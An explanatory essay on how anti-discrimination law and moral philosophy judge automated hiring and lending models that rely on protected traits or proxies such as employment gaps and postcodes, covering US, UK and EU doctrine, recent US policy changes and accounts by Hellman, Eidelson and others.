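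American law gives more weight to the defendant's state of mind. The plaintiff in a disparate-treatment case must prove discriminatory intent or motive, although a rule that explicitly discriminates can be enough. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a battery manufacturer discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though it wanted to protect their future children. An employer that knowingly gives a model each applicant's sex and acts on lower scores for women would probably be in a similar position. Intent is much harder to prove if the employer bought a model that had learned from past data to mark down women's CVs. A name-swap test can show the effect on the score, but not why the employer chose or kept the model.

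Plaintiffs without direct evidence of intent often use the order of proof from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker presents basic facts that suggest discrimination, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the worker then tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. Evidence that the model relies on a protected trait could help the worker at the last stage. If the employer says the model rejected a woman for lack of experience, but the model accepts the same CV under a man's name, the stated reason looks false.

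### Disparate impact in three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended it to unintentional discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to how regulators have used the doctrine, describes the test in three steps.

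Suppose a firm uses a model to choose whom to interview. A tester finds that changing an applicant's recorded sex does not change the score, but adding an employment gap lowers it. The model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women.

In **step one**, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The tester's finding suggests that the use of employment gaps could be that practice, but doesn't establish how much of the disparity it causes among the firm's real applicants. An investigator could re-score the same 2,000 people with the effect of employment gaps removed. If the model then selected 290 men and 275 women, most of the disparity would have disappeared. If the numbers barely changed, the plaintiff would have to look for another cause.

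Courts require a plaintiff to identify the specific practice that causes a disparity because of *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a claim based only on the different racial make-up of two kinds of job at an Alaskan salmon cannery. Congress later allowed a plaintiff to challenge a whole decision-making process if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter a great deal for neural networks, because attribution methods may divide credit among correlated features almost arbitrarily.

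The disparity also has to be large enough. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate here is 21% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.7. The employment regulator voted to rescind the four-fifths rule in December 2026.

At **step two**, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This requires evidence that people with employment gaps do this job worse, such as data on how earlier recruits performed. The tester's finding doesn't provide that evidence. Neither does accuracy on the training data if the model learned from past interview decisions, because it may then predict only which applicants previous managers liked.

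At **step three**, the plaintiff can still win against a job-related practice by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Reliance tests are useful again here because they suggest what to change. The plaintiff might propose the same model without the employment-gap feature, but would need evidence that the people it selects perform as well. The employer cannot set a lower cut-off for women, because Title VII separately prohibits different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex.

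### Indirect discrimination in the UK and EU

Under the UK's Equality Act, the claimant identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected attribute, and the claimant personally, at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then show that the provision, criterion or practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use nearly the same test, requiring a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

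A claimant doesn't have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group. The Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues and nobody knew why. By the same reasoning, someone rejected by a hiring model could challenge the use of the model as a whole without finding the responsible feature, but they would still need to show that the model caused the disadvantage. British courts also avoid a fixed statistical threshold, so they would weigh the 21% and 30% selection rates as evidence in context.

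Evidence that a model relies on a feature also leaves most of the question of justification open. The employer has to identify a real need and show that the model meets it, that using the model is reasonably necessary, and that the benefit outweighs the harm to the disadvantaged group. Whether a less discriminatory method is available is part of this judgement, whereas under Title VII it is a separate third step that the plaintiff must prove. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* warns against comparing a model only with other models, because the less discriminatory alternative may be to stop automating the decision.

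### How the target and the variables enter the analysis

Justification depends heavily on what developers choose, before training, to have the model predict and what information they let it use. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* connects both choices to the legal tests. The prediction target, *y*, corresponds to the legitimate aim. Protecting the repayment of loans is a legitimate aim for a lender, so default is a legitimate target. But lenders can't observe future defaults, so they train the model on records that serve as a proxy. If those records come from another country or reflect a period of prejudiced lending, the model may be predicting something other than the target that the aim justifies.

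The paper then sorts inputs by whether they are part of the *true data-generating process*, the unknown process that produces the outcome. A legitimate variable would improve predictions even if the developer knew all the true causes. Hair length correlates with gender, but nobody has a plausible account of how it affects repayment, so it is not legitimate in lending. ZIP code stands in for terrain and past flooding, so it is legitimate for pricing flood insurance. It is not legitimate for judging university applicants, because where someone lives has no bearing on academic merit and probably stands in for race or social class.

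This classification also changes which group differences matter. Let π be a person's true probability of the outcome and π̂ the model's estimate. The estimation error is

ε = π̂ − π

The paper proposes *conditional estimation parity*, under which people with the same legitimate variables have the same average error whatever their protected attribute:

E[ε | protected attribute, legitimate variables] = E[ε | legitimate variables]

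Suppose men and women with the same income, debts and employment all have a true default risk of 8%, but the model estimates 8% for the women and 12% for the men. The extra four percentage points are the developer's error, and they disadvantage men. If the men's true risk were 12%, the estimate would be accurate, but the lender might still have no right to act on the difference.

The weakness is that nobody observes π, so a developer who decides that a variable belongs in the true process is making a causal judgement that a court may reject. The paper is most useful as a list of points that a developer will have to defend.

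The paper illustrates this with a decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system gave him points according to how common bad credit records were among people of his gender, first language, age and place of residence. It did not use his income. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman, which is the kind of result a one-cue test produces.

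The Tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but said this meant assessing the individual's own credit history, income and assets. It then considered each variable separately. Age might have been acceptable for young applicants with little credit history. First language divided people along ethnic lines, and the model ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers. The bank had no evidence that where applicants lived affected their ability to repay. EU law prohibited the use of gender. The Tribunal banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine.

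The paper interprets the last point to mean that gender should not be part of the true data-generating process. That seems wrong, because a legal prohibition cannot change whether women repay more often than men. The Tribunal's reasoning, as the paper describes it, is clearer. A variable must be both relevant to repayment and legally permitted, so the law could prohibit using gender even if it is relevant.

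### Accurate predictions can be unlawful

The EU ban on pricing insurance by gender came from the Court of Justice's 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums on new contracts, but let member states exempt them where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate actuarial data supported the difference. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, where insurers had a statistical reason to charge men more because women live longer on average. The consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid.

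The Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as comparable for that purpose, but the exemption had no end date, so states could have kept unequal premiums indefinitely. The Court held that this was incompatible with the bans on sex discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not find that the actuarial data were wrong. Its reasoning does not rule out all use of group statistics by insurers, and insurers in the UK may still use age to price risk.

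The ruling also left some features that correlate with sex lawful. In guidelines issued later in 2011, the European Commission allowed motor insurers to charge more for cars with powerful engines even though men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. It did not allow them to price by the driver's height or weight. Engine size and height both correlate with sex, so that correlation alone does not determine whether insurers may use a feature.

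The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer required women to contribute more than men because women, on average, draw a pension for longer. The Court accepted that this was true on average but held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average woman. Title VII applies to employers, however, and most American states still allow insurers to set prices by sex for life insurance that people buy themselves.

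### Distinctions that the law permits or requires

Discrimination law also allows some reliance on protected attributes. Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin where this is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. This narrow exception does not cover race. The UK's equivalent can cover race as well as sex, but the employer must show that the work calls for the requirement and that the requirement is proportionate. A theatre that filters applications for a male role by sex could probably rely on such an exception. It could not use the same filter to choose its accountants, even though a test of the filter would give identical results in both cases.

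Ignoring an attribute can itself break the law. Title VII requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless doing so would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which involved a postal worker who would not work on Sundays for religious reasons, the Supreme Court held that a hardship is undue only if the burden is substantial in the context of the employer's business. A scheduling model might lower a worker's reliability score after every refused Saturday shift. Even if the model receives no information about religion and applies the same rule to everybody, an employer that dismissed a Jewish worker because of the score could be liable. To comply, the employer might have to tell the model which refusals were religious.

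The equivalent duty in UK law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. A worker who objects to Saturday shifts on religious grounds would normally have to claim indirect discrimination instead.

### American federal policy since 2025

The federal government's willingness to enforce disparate-impact law has changed more than the written law itself. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

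In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion would make each of the three steps harder for workers. They would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would only have to show that the practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers would then need specific evidence that an alternative was available and equally effective. Under this opinion, the firm could probably defend the interview model's use of employment gaps with a plausible explanation and no performance data.

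The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its own guidance. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to rescind the 1978 selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. That day it also voted to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographics of their workforces (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*). None of these votes changes Title VII's three steps, but workers will have less public data to prove the first step.

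The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Since 1977 the regulation had included an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. *12 CFR Part 1002* states the CFPB's new position that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

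The new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected attribute, according to the official commentary quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. A lender that picked ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers would break this rule, but one whose model had found the same ZIP codes by itself probably would not, unless someone could prove intent.

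The rule also restricts the use of protected traits to help disadvantaged groups. Lenders could previously offer special credit programmes to people who shared a race or sex and would otherwise have struggled to borrow, but for-profit lenders may no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. So a practice that a regulator had accepted as a remedy for unequal access became unlawful within the same year.

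Two lawsuits seek to overturn these changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB failed to answer public comments properly. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Courts can reject the CFPB's reading of the Act because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

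The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took the same side in August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* commits it to bring no more disparate-impact cases of any kind. The FTC will still sue lenders for intentional discrimination. The statement does not bind private plaintiffs or states, or override other federal laws.

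Workers can therefore still sue under Title VII. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which protects people seeking mortgages and other home-secured loans, covers disparate impact. However, the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. State law may go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. According to NCLC, New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law.

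### The American dispute over disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it encourages the discrimination that the law forbids. They often cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The candidates who had passed sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the government cannot pressure employers into race-based decisions that it could not lawfully make itself.

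A second objection is that the doctrine is too broad, because almost any requirement affects some groups more than others. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact. She has never had to pay. If nearly every criterion meets the first step, regulators have great freedom to choose whom to pursue. The FTC adds that an accusation of racism carries a heavy stigma, so the government should have evidence of a discriminatory motive before making one.

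Defenders reply that a disparity alone has never been enough to make an employer liable. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), by the National Women's Law Center, emphasises that employers can justify any requirement that predicts who will do the job well. It gives the example of credit checks, which exclude people who once missed a student-loan payment even if the job has nothing to do with money. These checks may hurt women and people of colour most, but when an employer drops the checks, everyone they wrongly excluded benefits. Defenders also point out that intent is hard to prove, which is especially true if nobody chose the rule that a model applies.

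The defenders have the stronger case about what the existing statute means. Congress required "business necessity", which is hard to read as covering mere convenience, and in 1991 it said it meant to restore the concept as the Supreme Court had used it before *Wards Cove*. The constitutional objection is more serious, because *Ricci* shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to act on race. But how far it applies depends on what the employer does in response. A firm improves its selection method when it stops using employment gaps because they don't predict performance. But if it adjusts its model until equal proportions of each race pass, it has done what the opponents object to and may face a disparate-treatment claim. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional.

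Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the Justice Department's opinion as complicating employers' decisions about whether to keep auditing their hiring tools. Stopping the audits would be risky because private plaintiffs can still sue over the disparities that an audit would have found.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action that began in 2023. Workday sells software that many large employers use to screen applications, and the plaintiffs allege that it discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed, accepting that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

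On 22 June 2026 she allowed two more sets of claims to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The first set relies on California's discrimination law. She held that this law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The second set alleges that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

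At this stage, the judge ruling on proxies decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether the software uses employment gaps or whether doing so would be unlawful. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider qualifications, not protected traits. That answer would not defeat a claim about proxies, because an employment gap may look like a fact about qualifications. The plaintiffs will need to show that the model lowers scores for gaps and that this screens out disabled applicants. Workday could then try to show that the criterion is job-related.

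### Collecting sensitive data to look for bias

Investigators often need to know people's race, religion or disability to measure a disparity, and privacy law may restrict their access to that information. The EU's data-protection regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so auditors can usually examine them more easily.

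The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 10(5) lets providers of these systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must protect the data, limit access to them, not pass them to others, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and delaying the high-risk rules, so developers need to check the text and dates in force before relying on Article 10(5).

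This exception permits a bank to use ethnic origin to check its credit model, but not to score applicants. It contains no test for whether a difference the bank finds is unlawful.

Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally prohibits American lenders from asking borrowers their race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC criticises this method for its high error rates among minorities and for relying on racial assumptions. The criticism of its accuracy is fair, but without estimates or recorded data, no one can measure a racial disparity in car loans.

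### One feature under several laws

Suppose a lender in New York unintentionally charges Black borrowers more for car loans because its pricing model uses ZIP code. Through 20 July 2026, Regulation B contained the effects test, so the lender might have had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. From 21 July, the regulation no longer required this, although a court may still decide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does.

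State law could still make the practice unlawful. If the lender offered loans secured on borrowers' homes, the Fair Housing Act would also apply. In London, the lender would have to show that using postcodes was a proportionate way of protecting repayment. Relying on the same feature can therefore be lawful in one place, sector or year and unlawful in another, even if every test of the model gives the same result.

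## Judging whether the reliance is morally wrong

A lender can use postcodes lawfully and still wrong the applicants it rejects. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, and each depends on different facts. Applying these accounts to a single case shows where they disagree.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 600 or more, and its model takes 40 points off anyone who applies from certain postcodes. Ruth, who is Black, lives in one of them. She would score 620 elsewhere, but the penalty brings her down to 580, so the lender rejects her. Tom, her white neighbour, has the same finances and gets the same result. Among people who would score 620 without the penalty, 10% default in the penalised postcodes and 5% default elsewhere. Black people are more likely than white people to live in those postcodes, partly because landlords and lenders once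 kept Black families out of other areas. The model learned the penalty from repayment records, and nobody at the lender chose it.

### What the managers think of the applicants

Whether the reliance is wrong may depend on what the people responsible believe. According to Sangiuliano, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in 1992 that discrimination is wrong when someone acts on a false belief that the victim has less moral worth. A credit model has no such beliefs, so on this view the verdict depends on why the lender's managers kept the penalty. They wrong Ruth if they kept it because they think Black customers matter less, but not if they kept it only because it predicts default.

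A thought experiment challenges this view. Two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals. One believes that animals matter less than people, while the other believes that they matter equally but experiments on them anyway. Even if the second scientist's belief is true, that scientist is no more respectful than the first. Likewise, a manager who sincerely believes in racial equality but ignores how the penalty affects Black applicants deserves no credit for the belief.

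Eidelson looks instead at how people reach a decision. Respect requires them to find out what is at stake for those affected and to give everyone's interests equal weight. Suppose the managers had removed a similar penalty within a week when residents of a wealthy postcode complained, but ignored the same complaint from Ruth's neighbours. They would have acted disrespectfully even if none of them held a racist belief. The philosopher Sophia Moreau extends this idea to negligence, so a lender that never checked whom its model disadvantages could also be at fault.

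But a lender with contemptuous managers and a lender with conscientious ones would reject the same people if they used identical models. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that someone's reasons usually affect how much blame they deserve, not whether the act was permissible. For example, rescuing a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward is still permissible. Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination, but Alexander came to think that the argument defeats the disrespect account. The argument is especially strong here because Ruth would have much the same complaint against either lender.

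### What the penalty expresses

In *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. An act demeans people if it expresses that they are inferior and comes from someone with power over them. What an act expresses depends on history and social convention, not on what the person doing it intended or how the people affected feel about it.

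The lender clearly has power over Ruth, but it is less clear whether lowering her score because of her postcode demeans her. A published list of excluded neighbourhoods would recall the city's history of housing discrimination, but a deduction hidden inside a model is harder to interpret as an insult. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, accepts that neutral criteria are far less likely to demean people than explicit distinctions by race or sex.

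Sangiuliano gives the counterexample of a tourist who says a local slur without knowing what it means. If the word harms nobody and the tourist was not to blame for not knowing, its conventional meaning hardly seems enough to make saying it wrong. A foreign lender that knew nothing of the city's past might be in a similar position. We could still object that its penalty harms Ruth, or that it should have looked into the history, but then harm or negligence explains the wrong, rather than the penalty's meaning. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning people can itself harm them by denying them social recognition. That may be true, but it brings the account close to one based on harm.

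### What happens to rejected applicants

Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *The badness of discrimination* (2006) that when discrimination is bad, it is bad because it harms people. In his later work, he gives more weight to harming people who are already undeservedly badly off. On this view, the verdict depends on how Ruth would have fared with the loan and how badly off she already is.

Of 100 applicants like Ruth, 90 would have repaid. Most of them lose something by being turned away, such as a home or a cheaper way to finance a car. The other ten would have defaulted, and rejection may have spared them the harm of defaulting. A lower rejection rate is therefore not always less harmful. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach disadvantaged applicants. Many of the new borrowers then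 lose their homes or go bankrupt, which leaves them worse off than if the bank had refused them.

The usual counterexample to harm-based accounts is discrimination that harms nobody. Suppose a racist manager imposed the postcode penalty out of contempt for Black customers, but Ruth gets a cheaper loan from another bank the next day, never learns about the manager's motive and is better off overall. Her rejection also doesn't affect the position of Black people in general. Many people would still think the manager wronged her. In *Harmless discrimination* (2015), Adam Slavny and Tom Parr argue that harm-based accounts implausibly deny this. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the manager has a bad character but did nothing impermissible. The dispute matters less for most real lending, because people who are refused credit usually lose something.

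In practice, it may also be hard to blame a single decision for harm to Black people as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that many small acts of discrimination add up to serious disadvantage, but any one act may contribute almost nothing. A manager who rejects one applicant could use this as an excuse, but the excuse is less convincing from a lender that applies the same penalty to hundreds of thousands of people.

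### Judging Ruth by her neighbours

Ruth might complain that the lender failed to treat her as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, which is compatible with generalising about them. If it meant never generalising, it would rule out credit scoring altogether, since Ruth's income counts in her favour only because other people with similar incomes have tended to repay.

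Whether the reliance is wrong then depends mainly on how much weight the lender gives to Ruth's own conduct. A model that uses her whole record of rent and debt payments, with a small adjustment for postcode, might be acceptable, but one that uses only her income and postcode probably would not be, because it substitutes her neighbours' defaults for her own choices.

Some critics doubt that evidence about Ruth differs in kind from evidence about her neighbours. Her own missed payments predict default only because other people who missed payments went on to default. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, argue that the two kinds of evidence do differ in principle. Eidelson's version depends less on this distinction because, even if a missed payment and a neighbour's default are both statistical evidence, only the missed payment reflects something Ruth did.

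Age limits are a better counterexample. A state that refuses driving licences to everyone under 16 ignores how carefully a particular 15-year-old drives, but few people think this seriously wrongs the 15-year-old. A defender could say that the restriction is temporary and everyone faces it in turn. These are good reasons, but they concern how the burden is shared, not whether the state respects anyone's choices. The account also gives Tom the same complaint as Ruth, so it can't explain why race should matter in this case.

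### Planning a life around an address

Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* describes another way of failing to treat people as equals, which is to deny them *deliberative freedom* when they have a right to it. This is the freedom to decide where to live, what work to do and whom to associate with, without always having to treat one of their own traits as a burden. People have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances. They are more likely to have it when the burden comes from other people's assumptions about them, and they lose it if exercising the freedom would harm others' interests too much.

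Suppose Ruth lives near her elderly mother. Moving away would raise her credit score but leave her mother without help. If insurers, employers and the police also treat Ruth differently because of her race or neighbourhood, she may have to consider her race in almost every major decision. Moreau's account would then support her complaint, unless removing the penalty would burden other borrowers too much. Tom also has to consider the postcode, but he probably doesn't have to consider his race.

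This account is awkward to apply to credit models because they are secret. If Ruth never learns that her postcode affects her score, she can't worry about it when deciding where to live, but hiding the penalty doesn't make it fairer. Sangiovanni argues more generally in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that deliberative freedom is not a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. One reason to think so is that people usually have to keep a trait constantly in mind because society disadvantages them for it in many areas of life, and that wider subordination may be the real wrong.

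Moreau can accept part of this, because her theory also counts subordination itself and the denial of basic goods as ways of treating people as unequal. Basic goods are those that people need to be, and be seen as, full and equal members of society. A mortgage could qualify where owning a home affects schooling and security, but a loan for a holiday would not.

### Adding to an earlier injustice

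Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* offers an account that fits the postcode case more closely. On this account, a person *compounds* an injustice by treating it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. For example, domestic abuse raises a woman's risk of dying, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge her more for life insurance. By making her pay more because she was abused, the insurer compounds the injustice, even though it did not commit the abuse.

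For Ruth, the history behind two correlations matters most: the one between postcode and race, and the one between postcode and default. Housing discrimination partly explains the first. As for the second, residents may default more often because employment discrimination has kept their wages low, in which case the penalty turns an effect of injustice into a reason for refusing credit. Or they may default more often because a local factory closed. Hellman thinks the penalty may compound injustice through either correlation, so the factory closure would not fully answer her objection.

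More accurate records would not remove this objection if Ruth's neighbours really do default twice as often because of past discrimination. Hellman worries that researchers focus on the problem of inaccurate data and neglect this one.

Hellman thinks that compounding an injustice is a reason against acting, but that other reasons can outweigh it. Someone may leave an abusive partner, for example, even if the partner's behaviour results from abuse in childhood. In lending, she suggests, the principle might help only applicants who fall slightly short. Ruth, who misses the cut-off by 20 points, is such an applicant. A lender that acts alone may also lose business to less scrupulous rivals, so a law that binds all lenders may be needed. Many American states have laws of this kind that protect victims of domestic violence from some insurance practices.

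In one of Eidelson's counterexamples, the state denies a prisoner early release because a personality test predicts that he will be violent. Childhood abuse affected his personality, so the state is using an effect of the abuse, but it would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes him only what it owes anyone who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation. By the same reasoning, an employer who rejects an applicant for lacking a necessary skill does not necessarily wrong her, even if she lacks it because an unjust school system failed to teach it.

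This objection seems right about the personality test, but it doesn't show that the lender did nothing wrong. Eidelson allows that using a criterion may express acceptance of an injustice if the criterion is useful only because of that injustice. Income would help to predict repayment even in a society with no history of racial discrimination, but Ruth's postcode might not. If the postcode predicts default only because discrimination concentrated poverty there, the lender profits from the injustice by using it in a way that it doesn't by using income.

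Eidelson also gives the example of a wealthy African who has recently moved to America and has suffered little racial injustice. An institution denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black applicants. The decision doesn't add to an earlier wrong against her, but it seems objectionable for much the same reason as the decisions in Hellman's cases. In response to such examples, Hellman maintains that compounding injustice is a wrong of its own and suggests that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

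Eidelson's own explanation is that *patterned inequality*, meaning inequality that follows the lines of race, sex or another socially important identity, does special damage. For example, if employers expect Black applicants to lack a skill, some of them will decide it isn't worth learning, and the expectation will come to look justified. Segregation makes this worse by concentrating disadvantage among people who depend on one another for contacts and help. On this account, the lender should ask whether the penalty will sustain the racial pattern, regardless of how the pattern began.

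Tom loses the same 40 points for the same reason, but helping him would do nothing to reduce racial inequality. Eidelson accepts that anti-discrimination law may protect one person and not another who is equally badly off. Reducing racial inequality is a plausible reason for such a law, but it is a less satisfactory explanation of what the lender did to Ruth, because her complaint is about her own treatment and not only about whether helping her would reduce that inequality.

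### The defence from accuracy

Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when a decision-maker uses group membership to predict how an individual will behave. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling in similar terms and considers which standards of fairness and justice should apply to it. The defence of such profiling is that a lender has to make predictions, and a model that ignores useful information will make worse ones.

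Suppose the lender drops the postcode penalty and approves everyone who would then score 620, half of whom live in the marked-down postcodes. Of these borrowers, 7.5% would default, compared with 5% if the lender approved only the applicants from elsewhere. The lender must then accept lower profits or charge other borrowers more, and some of those borrowers may be as poor as Ruth. Lending to people who will default can also harm them. Hellman agrees that the lender has good reasons to use accurate predictions.

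Some defenders of statistical discrimination accept limits on it. The blog post *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination* suggests giving people a chance when little would be lost by doing so. It also argues that some institutions have promised to judge people on narrower evidence. For example, a professor might predict students' abilities better by combining coursework with outside information, but should still grade only the coursework.

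An obvious problem with the defence is that prejudice can be profitable. A restaurant owner whose customers are racist may lose money by hiring Black waiters. Race then predicts how hiring someone will affect profits, but refusing to hire Black waiters is still discrimination.

Relying on accurate averages can also distribute errors very unevenly. The lender's estimates are correct in both places. But if it rejects 100 applicants like Ruth, it turns away 90 who would have repaid. If it approves 100 otherwise similar applicants from elsewhere, it lends to five who will default. Only applicants in the marked-down postcodes are wrongly refused. Eidelson points out that a process that picks the "best bets" will tend to favour the privileged even more than one that could pick the people who would do best, because disadvantaged people who would succeed often have less promising records.

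The penalty could also help create the correlation used to justify it. If lenders refuse credit to a neighbourhood, its residents may find it harder to start businesses or survive a temporary loss of income, and more of them may default later. These concerns don't show that the lender should ignore accuracy, but they make it important to ask how much accuracy the penalty adds and whether the lender could get most of that gain in another way.

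### Whether past injustice requires equal approval rates

If injustice explains why Ruth's neighbours default more often, a simple remedy would be to approve the same share of Black and white applicants:

P(approved | Black) = P(approved | white)

Computer scientists call this condition *statistical parity* or *independence*. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines when morality requires it. The paper builds on work by Friedler and colleagues, who distinguished the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about from the evidence it can observe. If two groups are equally reliable borrowers but their records make one group look less reliable, *measurement bias* has distorted the evidence, and equal approval rates would correct for it.

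Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people's circumstances affect how much of their inborn potential they realise. They call this effect *life's bias*. Low wages caused by discrimination could make Ruth less able to repay even if her records had no errors. People are no more responsible for such circumstances than for errors in their records, so it seems natural to correct for both.

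However, not every effect of upbringing is unjust. Suppose one community reads more bedtime stories to its children, who then do better at school. Some philosophers would count the inequality as unfair because the children did not choose it, while others would see nothing wrong with parents reading to their children. Hertweck and colleagues therefore narrow the proposal to require equal rates if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and the difference between them comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

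If Black and white people have the same innate potential to become reliable borrowers, this rule would require the lender to approve both groups at the same rate. Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule with two counterexamples, one for each direction of "if and only if".

The case against the "if" involves a severe disease present from birth. Members of a green group and an orange group would normally face the same risk, but job discrimination has forced many green families to live near polluting factories. Pollution during pregnancy makes the disease more likely, so more green children have it. A treatment before birth cures the disease but causes monthly migraines, a much smaller burden. Doctors have a perfectly accurate prenatal test for the disease.

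If the doctors follow the test, green patients will receive the treatment more often. Under the rule, this is unfair because the groups have equal potential and injustice caused the difference. But to equalise the rates, the doctors would have to leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy one migraines for no benefit. Following the test gives every patient the better of the two outcomes, so nobody has reason to want a different decision. The argument doesn't require anybody to suffer for the greater good. It refutes the rule convincingly, since the right response to the injustice is to clean up the pollution rather than misallocate the treatment.

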